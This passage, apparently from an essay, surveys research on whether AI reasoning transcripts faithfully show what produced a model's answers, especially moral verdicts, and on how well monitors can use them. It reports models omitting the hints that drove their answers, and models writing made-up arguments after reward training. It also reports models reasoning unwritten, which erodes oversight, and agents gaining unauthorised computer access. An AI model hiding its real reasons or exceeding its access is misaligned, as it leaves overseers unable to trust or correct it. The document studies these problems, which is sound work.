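They picked these five from 21 candidates by scoring each for qualities such as how much it would reveal and whether outsiders could verify it. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. All three fully reported the benefit to monitors and only partly reported the other four. The companies mostly tested themselves, using their own methods, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or compare the results. Access to the raw text comes first on the list because nobody can verify a score for legibility or faithfulness without it.

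Developers that took part in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave limited access to raw transcripts from their internal models under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said that it may grant similar access for specific purposes.

The proposal is meant to help catch dangerous behaviour, and a monitor that is good at spotting sabotage may not be able to judge an argument about future generations. For moral verdicts, the most useful part of the proposal is access, but Davies and Bearman would limit it to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. That limit is reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but it would probably exclude many of the people with the strongest objections to a moral verdict, such as farmers in a poor country that would lose income to the reserve.

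Disclosure also does not stop a company from making its models harder to examine. OpenAI reported that transcripts from its GPT-6 Astra model were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. It drew heavy criticism but released the model anyway. *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode without effective intervention. It also calls for developers to track and report such changes.

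Lawyers have also begun to object. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinise. They start from incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, had already warned that agents would become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

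Criminal law illustrates why being able to examine an AI agent's reasoning matters for accountability. As Just Security explains, a conviction generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, because society mostly reserves punishment for people who acted deliberately. Ordinary computer logs can show that an agent broke into a server, but the reasoning transcript may be the best available evidence of whether the break-in was planned or a blunder.

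If the asteroid reserve were too small, the people who lost out would not yet exist. Courts could hold the company liable for any harm without needing the transcript, as they already can with some defective products, but only once there was a victim who could point to the damage. Until then, anyone who wanted to hold the company to account would have to do so for the way the model reached its verdict, and would need the transcript as evidence.

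## Whether the transcript produced the answer

Even a complete and genuine transcript may be a rationalisation. In the asteroid example, the five steps could read the same even if the hint about the chairman's wishes, rather than the steps, produced the verdict. To find out which did, researchers have to change the steps or the hint and see whether the verdict changes.

### Faithfulness as a causal claim

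Let x stand for everything the model receives before it starts writing, r for the transcript and y for the verdict. The model samples a transcript from p(r | x), which gives the probability of each possible transcript for that input. It then samples a verdict from p(y | x, r). The overall probability of a verdict is therefore

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

where the sum covers every transcript the model could write. The last term contains x as well as r because the model still has the question available when it answers. The verdict can depend directly on the question, hint included, and bypass the transcript.

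Suppose models A and B each argue for a reserve in 99% of runs and against one in the rest. After arguing for a reserve, both recommend a tenth 98% of the time. After arguing against one, A recommends a tenth 5% of the time and B 96% of the time. In ordinary use they look almost the same, since A recommends a tenth in about 97% of runs and B in about 98%. But A's verdict depends heavily on the argument it has written, while B's hardly does. An auditor could discover this by giving both models an argument against a reserve and having them answer.

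Even this would not show whether a transcript is faithful. A model might weigh the right considerations internally, settle on a tenth, and write those considerations down accurately. Its transcript would be faithful even though the verdict did not depend on the text. Or the hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which leads it to a tenth. The text would then have helped to produce the verdict but left out one of its causes.

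In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues require stated reasons to be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The reasons must also be complete, which means disclosing the causes that mattered but not every internal operation. The paper also counts sound reasoning as part of faithfulness, but it is clearer to keep the two apart, because a model can faithfully record a bad argument and an auditor would want to see it.

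### Faithful, legible and useful transcripts

Researchers need to test a transcript with readers to show that people can follow it, and to compare an overseer's performance with and without it to show that it is useful. Neither result shows what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how these kinds of evidence can diverge.

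In one example, an open-weight DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded its analyses. The jury had the code, the transcript, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched those of human reviewers only 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched them 53% of the time. All three jurors accepted one coherent explanation of a flaw that did not exist. In the other example, the researchers falsely told the model that an expert favoured a wrong answer. An AI monitor correctly identified whether the answer had changed in all 22 test cases, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. An overseer can therefore fail because it lacks skill, regardless of the transcript's quality, or succeed at a task that doesn't require the transcript.

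### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce one. They add a hint to a question and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. In those cases the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful transcript should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

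In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, mentioned in their transcripts the hints they had used to answer questions. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Transcripts that left out a hint the model had used were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints to save space.

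The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its written working would also report that working more accurately. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but it levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of transcripts. Many transcripts instead contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer.

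That last experiment is the most worrying for moral verdicts. A developer might reward, on purpose or by accident, verdicts that its customers like, and the model could learn to produce those verdicts along with respectable arguments that never mention the customers.

More recent rates are hard to compare with these. Li and colleagues found that 73% of the transcripts they examined mentioned the expert's supposed opinion, but they had only about 30 cases, selected for other tests, and they counted any transcript that treated the opinion as a consideration. Other researchers count a transcript only if it acknowledges that the hint affected the answer. *CRoS* (October 2026) follows this stricter rule. It describes its rate as the share of transcripts that acknowledge the hint's influence, among cases where the model switched from the right answer to the hinted wrong one. The questions are open-ended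 to reduce chance matches with the hint. On a question with four options, a model that abandoned the right answer at random would choose the hinted one a third of the time, and the researchers would wrongly record a hidden influence.

A hint test can prove that transcripts leave out real causes, but passing one shows only that a model mentions the kinds of hint the testers planted. For example, training might still have given the model a preference for equal division that decides its verdicts but never appears in its arguments. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that models might be less able to leave out their real reasons on harder tasks.

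### Cutting the transcript short

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to write, it should give the same answer when researchers interrupt it. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this idea to study soft reasoning problems, which call for common sense or analysis more than calculation. They included questions from a law school admission test, and added graduate-level science questions as a harder comparison. They divided each transcript into steps, asked for an answer after each one, and recorded how probable the model's eventual answer was at that point.

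Distilled models, trained on a stronger model's transcripts, changed their initial answer in 65% of cases. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did so in 24%, about the same as the 25% for ordinary chatbots asked to reason step by step. So about three quarters of the time, these reasoning models' transcripts ended in the answer the model would have given without them. Moral questions seem closer to these problems than to arithmetic, and Madur similarly found that switching reasoning on seldom changed a model's usual moral verdict.

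An unchanged answer does not prove that the transcript was a rationalisation. A judge may expect to acquit, listen carefully to the prosecution, and still acquit. The step-by-step probabilities help distinguish such deliberation from rationalisation. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, they were often flat from the beginning, except on the science questions. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, they changed noticeably even when the answer stayed the same, which suggests that the text had some effect.

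Lewis-Lim and colleagues also combined this test with planted hints. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose as the transcript went on, so the transcript influenced the answer, but it was unfaithful because it never mentioned the hint. In the reasoning models, that probability was high from the start and stayed high, so the transcript had no influence, even when it correctly attributed the answer to the hint.

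### Deleting and corrupting steps

A more precise test changes one step and leaves the others alone. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a study of 16 frontier models, found that on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. Steps whose removal left the answer unchanged may still have contributed to it, because a transcript can contain two good reasons for a diagnosis, and removing one leaves the other in place. A doctor with two good reasons would also keep the diagnosis after losing one of them.

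Replacing a step with an error is a harsher test, because the model then has to follow the false statement or reject it. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini inserted four types of error into the transcripts of eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 30 problems. Each model had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. By the study's measure, the models were faithful in 56.1% of the 1,320 trials. The newest scored 67–69%, older ones 50–59% and the smallest 35–42%. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies have since released stronger ones. The scores may also partly measure how well the models follow instructions, since a model can follow a corrupted argument when asked without having relied on the original one.

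When asked whether a corrupted transcript contained a mistake, the models found it only 1.5% of the time, or 4.1% with a hint. Saffarini warns other auditors that a rigid "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template can inflate this rate. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the transcripts followed such a template, because the models then only had to match strings of text.

Many transcripts end with a sentence such as "The answer is B". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tended to repeat that answer even when the reasoning above it supported a different one. A researcher who corrupts a middle step but leaves the last line in place may therefore wrongly conclude that the step had no effect on the answer.

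Some steps seem to have no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) took the steps its method had flagged and replaced their text with text from other transcripts. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, except on a benchmark of logical deductions in which each step depends closely on earlier ones, where it fell by 8.8 points.

### When the text is load-bearing

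That exception fits a wider pattern. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard for them. Jia and Mu took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The model could reach the correct answer without mentioning the error, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

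The table gives the share of altered transcripts that led to a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The comparison across columns is not quite fair, because in the main experiment the researchers altered numbers in the school problems and statements in the rest. They then tested altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, and Gemma went wrong 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on the school problems. Among the exam subjects, which all used the same format and kinds of alteration, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a test of global facts.

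The labels were noisier for the puzzles. Gemma's rate on them was 44% by the study's own labels, but 24% according to human annotators who checked a random sample. The annotators' figure was still higher than the 15% they found for the exam questions and the zero they found for school mathematics. Silent avoidance of an error was even harder to distinguish from open correction. Between 4% and 89% of the transcripts that avoided the error counted as silent, depending on how the researchers worded their instructions to the AI judge.

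The DeepSeek model resisted altered steps much better than the other two, probably because it was trained to imitate a model that had learned to check its work through reinforcement learning. None of the three has more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the best current models.

Jia and Mu see two problems for an overseer who wants to stop mistakes. On easy tasks, the transcript shows little about where the answer came from, and on hard tasks, the model may follow an error through to its answer before anyone can intervene. An auditor who reads the transcript afterwards is in a better position, since on hard tasks it is likely to contain the mistake.

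It isn't obvious what counts as a hard moral question for a model. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often the model was wrong, which requires an answer key. In the asteroid example, the model probably needs written calculation to work out how much of a reserve would survive for several centuries, but probably not to judge that one ought to give a large benefit with little sacrifice. The factual steps in a moral transcript could therefore help produce the conclusion while the moral premises don't, and the premises are what critics can least easily check by other means.

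### Testing the first step of the reserve argument

The first step of the invented transcript states that people who live later count equally with people who live now. The argument needs a premise like this, but the model might have reached the same verdict without it. To test this, an auditor could delete that sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue. If the auditor deleted only that sentence, the model could copy the conclusion, "hold a tenth", from the remaining text.

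One run without the first step would prove little, because the verdict can vary from run to run. Suppose the model recommends a tenth in 46 of 50 continuations with that step. If it does so in 44 of 50 without the step, chance could easily explain the difference. If the number falls to 12, the recommendation depends heavily on the step.

A result of 44 would still have two possible explanations. The hint about the chairman may have fixed the verdict, or the model may assume that future people count equally whether or not it writes this down, as many human authors would. To separate these, the auditor could replace the step with its opposite, such as the claim that people who live later count for a hundredth as much. If the model then recommended a much smaller reserve, it would be responding to the premise. If it wrote that the claim was mistaken and recommended a tenth, the new transcript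 would at least show that it treats equality as important enough to defend. It would be a bad sign if the model accepted the claim and still recommended a tenth.

The auditor should also repeat the test without the hint, since the hint could affect the verdict both through the transcript and independently of it. All of this requires an open-weight model or the company's cooperation.

### Looking inside the model

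Researchers can test whether the verdict depends on the transcript by changing its text. To check whether the transcript accurately describes the computation, they have to examine the numbers inside the network.

In the best-known example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found, as Barez and colleagues recount, that it combined a rough estimate of the total with more exact arithmetic. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation was false, but the model gave it after answering, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes beforehand. Tracing a computation this way is laborious, and researchers have done it only for small examples.

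A less demanding method is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict something from a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues used a probe to detect whether their DeepSeek model's security analysis contained steps such as tracing the flow of data. But a classifier that used only the text did about as well. The activity was recorded while the model was processing its own transcript again, so the probe may only have detected what the text contained.

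Interventions give stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the pattern of activity that their probe associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. They also tried to find where the false expert opinion acted by copying activity from a run without it into a run with it, but seven such tests found no compact location. The influence might be spread across the network, or the methods might be too crude to find it. Similarly, Jia and Mu's probes predicted fairly well whether a model would follow an altered step, but pushing the activity in the corresponding direction mostly failed to change what the model did.

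A probe could at best show that the model represents a moral premise, such as the idea that future people count equally. To show that this representation led to the verdict, researchers would need to intervene on it successfully, and they cannot yet do that reliably even for a question as simple as whether a model deferred to a professor.

### Judging a single transcript

Most of these results are averages, but the international body would need to know whether the one transcript in front of it is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 individual transcripts from four models. The experts judged about a third unfaithful, including 185 of the 790 that reached a correct answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

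Sometimes readers can tell from the transcript itself that it omits part of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a transcript in which the model calculated a triangle's longest side as 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without comment. The correction must have happened outside the written steps.

But the two experts saw only the text and, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, could not observe the models' computations. Their close agreement shows that they applied the same criteria consistently, not that they were right about those computations. A smooth rationalisation would pass their inspection, and a faithful transcript with a missing step might fail.

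### Transcripts that have to be informative

The case for reading transcripts is strongest when the model cannot do the task without writing one. A language model can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence for each token. If a problem needs more dependent steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so part of the computation passes through the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies as finding that transcripts tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well, but it also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer.

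OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading transcripts can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many organisations, called the method imperfect and possibly fragile but recommended investing in it alongside other safeguards. A transcript can be useful without being complete, because an overseer who finds a plan to cheat has learned something important even if the transcript omits some of the model's motives.

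Developers may also be able to make transcripts more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a paper from October, reward a model when its transcript makes its own output easier to predict. For each question the model produces n transcripts and n outputs. Apart from an adjustment for length, the reward for output yᵢ and its transcript rᵢ is

log p(yᵢ | x, rᵢ) − log [ (1/n) Σₖ p(yᵢ | x, rₖ) ]

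The first term is high if the output is likely after its own transcript, and the subtracted term is high if the output is likely on average across all n transcripts. Suppose a model recommends a tenth with probability 0.9 after its own transcript and 0.1 after each of three others. The average over the four is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. Model B, from the beginning of this section, would recommend a tenth with almost the same probability after every transcript, so its reward would be close to zero. The training concentrates on the least informative transcripts. It also penalises changes in how the model responds to a given transcript, so that the model cannot easily turn ordinary words into a private code.

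In one experiment, the researchers first trained an open-weight OpenAI model to write shorter transcripts, which lowered its average score for complete and legible reasoning on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On a mathematics test that the training had not covered, it recovered only 24%. The researchers also report that the gains came with better faithfulness.

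However, a transcript can earn the full reward without naming every cause. If the hint about the chairman made the model write a one-sided argument, and that argument made it choose a tenth, the transcript could earn the full reward without mentioning the chairman. Anwar and colleagues also note that a model can improve either by revealing the strategy it already used or by switching to a different one with different outputs. On moral questions, a switch would mean that training for transparency had changed the model's verdicts, so a developer should compare the verdicts from before and after training.

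Models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found in November that better initial training and some design changes improve this ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that newer models can do more unwritten reasoning, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warned that several of the properties overseers rely on are weakening. If one model has to write out a calculation about the asteroid reserve, its successor may be able to do it silently, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

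## How moral transcripts relate to moral verdicts

A transcript is most likely to show where an answer came from when the model had to write out its reasoning to reach that answer, which moral questions seldom require. Several research groups have directly compared models' written moral reasoning with their verdicts, but the results are harder to interpret than those for mathematics or medicine, largely because of the nature of moral questions.

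### Why moral questions are a hard case

Moral arguments can be short. The argument for the asteroid reserve has five steps, and only the size of the share requires calculation. Deciding whether to accept a manager's praise for work a colleague did requires no calculation. A model can probably reach a verdict on a question like that before it writes its first word.

Moral theories also often agree about what to do. A utilitarian could support a reserve because it raises total welfare, a contractualist because nobody could reasonably reject a rule that leaves something for later generations, and a believer in stewardship because the living hold the asteroid belt in trust. If the hint about the chairman fixed the verdict, the model could still choose among several respectable arguments for it. A moral rationalisation may therefore contain no false step, unlike the working for a wrong answer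 in arithmetic, which must contain one that a reader can find.

Moral questions also have no answer key to expose a bad step. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer, then sorted 500 transcripts in which a model had given in to a misleading claim of this kind. In 35% of the transcripts on factual questions, the model reached the right conclusion and then gave the wrong answer, a contradiction that a careful reader could catch. This happened in only 16% of the transcripts on moral questions. The reasoning itself was flawed in 82% of the moral transcripts, compared with 63% of the factual ones. In those cases, the text led to the answer that the model had been pushed towards, without an obvious contradiction.

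Without any pressure, the models matched the moral benchmark's labels 50% of the time on two-option questions, no better than guessing. Even GPT-4o matched them only 49% of the time. Either the reformatted questions confused the models or the labels were unreliable. In both cases, marking a conclusion as "right" is less informative for the moral transcripts than for the factual ones, which weakens the comparison between them.

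### Switching the reasoning on and off

Madur tested five models on 100 scenarios and found that switching off the transcript changed few verdicts, which suggests that the transcript did little to produce them. Madur also had each model choose the ethical theory behind its verdict from six labels, such as "utilitarian" and "care ethics". In every model, switching off the transcript changed the label more often than the verdict.

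| Model | Usual verdict changed | Named theory changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Madur concludes that reasoning more often relabels the rationale than changes the verdict. This may overstate the effect of reasoning, because the label also varied between identical repeat runs, so chance could account for much of the change in the third column. Even so, a theory that appears in some runs and not others while the verdict stays the same probably did not produce the verdict.

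The moral theory a model names may not match its own transcript. Madur counted words typical of each theory and checked whether the theory whose words appeared most often in the transcript was the one the model had named. They matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The figure for Claude is very unreliable, because only 25 of its 286 pieces of reasoning contained any of the words. Claude tends to write phrases like "respecting the person's autonomy" rather than the terms Madur counted, such as "categorical imperative". Anthropic also returned something closer to a summary than a transcript.

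The models gave the same verdict on most scenarios. Madur measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. Some of that agreement may come from memorization, since trolley problems and their usual solutions appear in many textbooks. On the 21 scenarios where at least one model gave a different verdict, which included torture in a ticking-bomb case and editing the genes of embryos, alpha was 0.08 without reasoning and 0.23 with it.

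Madur picked these scenarios because the models disagreed about them, so an alpha of 0.08, which is close to chance agreement, does not show that the models chose their verdicts at random. With five models and two possible verdicts, a disputed scenario splits either four to one, so that six of the ten pairs of models agree, or three to two, so that four do. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed, so in about 15 of the 21 disputes one model dissented from the other four.

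With reasoning on, the average rose to 6.7 pairs. However, some of the original disagreement was presumably due to chance and would have shrunk in a second set of runs even with reasoning off. Four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, where agreement could only fall, gained a dissenter. Madur treats the improvement as suggestive, and a stronger claim would be hard to support.

One better sign that the reasoning affected the verdicts came from ten cases that Madur wrote in three versions each, changing only details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict depended on these details in three of the ten cases without reasoning and in one with it. The number fell from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for the other two models. Ten cases are too few to settle anything, but one would hope for this kind of change from deliberation.

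### Reasons before and after the choice

Text written before a verdict seems to matter more in messier cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four ordinary chatbots assign blame in personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Requiring the chatbots to explain themselves before giving a verdict, instead of afterwards, changed 23% of the verdicts. When the chatbots were given the same request again, their verdicts differed on only 4% to 13% of disputes. They were also more likely to blame both sides or neither if they explained first.

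The rate is higher than Madur's partly because there were five possible verdicts instead of two and because quarrels between flatmates have no standard answer. So the order of writing can affect a moral verdict when the case is close.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 transcripts from three reasoning models and found that the model checked or reconsidered its leaning in 46% of them. Verdicts were less stable in those cases. When a model reconsidered under all three ways of posing the question, it gave the same verdict each time in 38% of cases, compared with 76% when it never reconsidered. This is probably because close cases lead to both reconsidering and unstable verdicts, since different models tended to reconsider on the same disputes. An auditor can therefore treat "but wait" in a transcript as a hint that the case is close, but not as evidence that the model resolved it well.

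The reasons a model gives before deciding also differ in kind from those it gives afterwards. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, which varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 kinds, half about outcomes, such as saving more lives, and half about duties, such as treating everyone equally. The score, from −1 to 1, was the share of reasons about outcomes minus the share about duties.

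The average score was 0.05 when models reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards. Samway and colleagues describe this as reasoning that favours duties and explanations that favour outcomes, but 0.05 is almost an even balance, so the reasoning leaned towards duties only in comparison with the explanations.

The reasons models gave before deciding and the reasons they gave afterward came from separate runs, in which the models also chose differently. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. The study therefore cannot show that models decide out of duty and then defend their decisions by pointing to results. To find out whether a model redescribes its own decision, researchers would have to keep the decision fixed and collect the model's reasons both before and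 after it.

The result also comes mainly from ordinary models that the researchers asked to think step by step, whereas an auditor would read the transcripts of trained reasoning models. When Samway and colleagues compared six trained reasoning models with similar ordinary ones, the reasoning models gave more weight to outcomes in five of the six pairs.

More encouragingly for auditors, the kinds of reason a model gave before deciding correlated more closely with its choices than the kinds it gave afterwards, although this does not show that the reasons caused the choices. In one less obvious case, models that appealed more often to the equal worth of all people, which the study counts as a duty, also saved the larger group more often. Knowing only that a model had cited a duty was therefore not enough to predict its choice.

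### Measuring moral text against Kohlberg's stages

A different test is whether a model's choices follow the principles in its text. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas in three prompt styles, and scored more than 600 answers on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale. The scale runs from avoiding punishment and pursuing self-interest, through winning approval and keeping the law, to social contracts and universal principles. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he cannot afford for his dying wife.

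The models' answers fell into the two highest stages 86% of the time, compared with roughly 20% in the human figures the study uses. Another 10% fell into the fourth stage, compared with roughly 50% for humans. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged above stage 5. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without teaching them to reason that way.

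Overall, the models' stated reasons were fairly consistent with their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models stated lofty principles and made choices that the study classed as stage three or four. This gap was largest in gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models.

A mismatch between a high-stage reason and a "low-stage choice" may be a product of the scoring rather than evidence of rationalisation, because Kohlberg's stages don't apply to choices. He scored the structure of a person's reasons and held that someone at any stage could argue for either answer. For example, a person might say that Heinz should not steal the drug because he would go to prison, or because no society could survive if everyone decided for himself which laws to obey. These reasons belong to widely separated stages, though they support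 the same choice.

The human baseline is doubtful too. Kasat and colleagues take it partly from the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded whom people wanted a self-driving car to spare but did not collect their reasons. Kohlberg's scale is also disputed. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that it undervalues reasons based on care for particular people. Kasat and colleagues treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a flaw, but it could equally be a virtue, because a mature adult who had thought about ethics for years would also reason at the same stage about every dilemma.

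Other language models assigned all the stage scores. Three judges gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but developers train such models to prefer the same elevated language that the scale rewards, so all three could make the same mistake. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend checking the scores against human ones. Even if the scores are wrong, models still write in the language of rights and principles about almost anything, so that language is no evidence of how carefully a model reached a particular verdict.

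### Reasoning that makes models more honest

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models choices between honesty and deception in which honesty had a downside. In one case, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers recorded how probable each option was before the model wrote anything and again after it deliberated. Before deliberating, models leaned towards honesty about 80% of the time, and reasoning usually made the honest option more probable. Recommendations generally became more honest the longer the models deliberated.

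If the models chose honesty because they found good arguments for it, a reader of the deliberation should be able to predict the decision. The researchers took equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases from Gemma 27B, cut each text off just before the decision, and asked another model to predict the outcome. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest cases but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Many of the texts that ended in deception read like balanced surveys of both options.

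Yuan and colleagues conclude that the text is an unreliable guide, which is true for deceptive choices, but the text still contains useful information. Out of 100 honest and 100 deceptive cases, the predictor would label about 56 deceptive and be right about 53 of them. It would label the other 144 honest and be wrong about 47. The predictor is therefore reliable when it labels a case deceptive but gives only weak reassurance when it labels one honest. The test may also understate how much information the full text contained, because the cut removed about 240 words on average, possibly including the passage in which the model weighed the two sides.

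Yuan and colleagues propose that deliberation helps because deceptive answers are unstable. Rephrasing the question, running it again or adding random noise to the model's internal activity changed deceptive recommendations into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Writing at length would have a similar effect, shifting the model's internal state until it settled into its more stable, honest default. Being asked to reason could make honesty more likely even before the model writes any reasoning. On this account, deliberation affects the verdict, but not mainly through its arguments.

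*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) offers evidence that content matters as well. It tested models that tended to act against their own moral judgement, comparing moral deliberation with a non-moral writing task of the same length. After deliberating, Llama-3.1 acted against its judgement 30% as often as it did after the non-moral task, and OLMo-3 did so 72% as often. If writing helped only by giving the model time to settle, both tasks should have worked equally well.

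The prediction test does not cover trained reasoning models, since Gemma is an ordinary model that the researchers asked to deliberate, but the international body should still take note of the test. A transcript that sets out both sides fairly and then recommends a tenth may look exemplary, yet a reader could not say why it recommends a tenth rather than a twentieth or nothing.

### Looking for moral reasons inside the model

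Researchers have also looked for moral considerations in the numbers inside the network. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), three models answered moral questions in four written steps, and another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps more than half the time, and only 16% to 18% of the answers kept to one theory throughout.

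A small change in emphasis could cause one of those switches, because the leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points. Using several theories doesn't seem to be a fault, since restricting models to one lowered their accuracy on the benchmark labels from 60.8% to 53.4%. The study also gives a reason to distrust model judges. The scoring model rated hardly any of the switches as justified, whereas human annotators accepted 94% of those they examined.

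Huang and colleagues then trained probes to predict the mix of theories at each step from the model's internal activity. The probes had 17% to 22% less error than a prediction based only on the step's position. But when the researchers altered this activity while the models were writing, the relationship between consistency and accuracy grew stronger in one model and disappeared in the other. So the internal activity contains some information about the theories, but it is still unclear what the models do with it.

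Other groups have more direct evidence that models use such traces. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) added patterns associated with moral concerns, such as harm or loyalty, to a model's internal activity, which changed the model's output. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) removed such patterns from a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing the pattern for one concern damaged text about that concern more than text about the others, but the study describes this check as preliminary and uncontrolled.

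In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) made no interventions, but they explained what observation alone can establish. They recorded which neurons, the network's small computing units, were most active in one model on 54 moral prompts, and used AI-generated descriptions of those neurons. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third in activity in trolley problems, compared with ninth in other dilemmas and role-play.

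Dasdan and colleagues reject the inference that 5% shows how little ethics matters to the model's answer, because moral reasoning could be spread over neurons that respond to people, numbers or death. They also reject the inference that a highly ranked neuron must have influenced the verdict. Only interventions can show what caused the model's decision, which is a separate question from how common ethical activity is, how highly it ranks and what the model decides.

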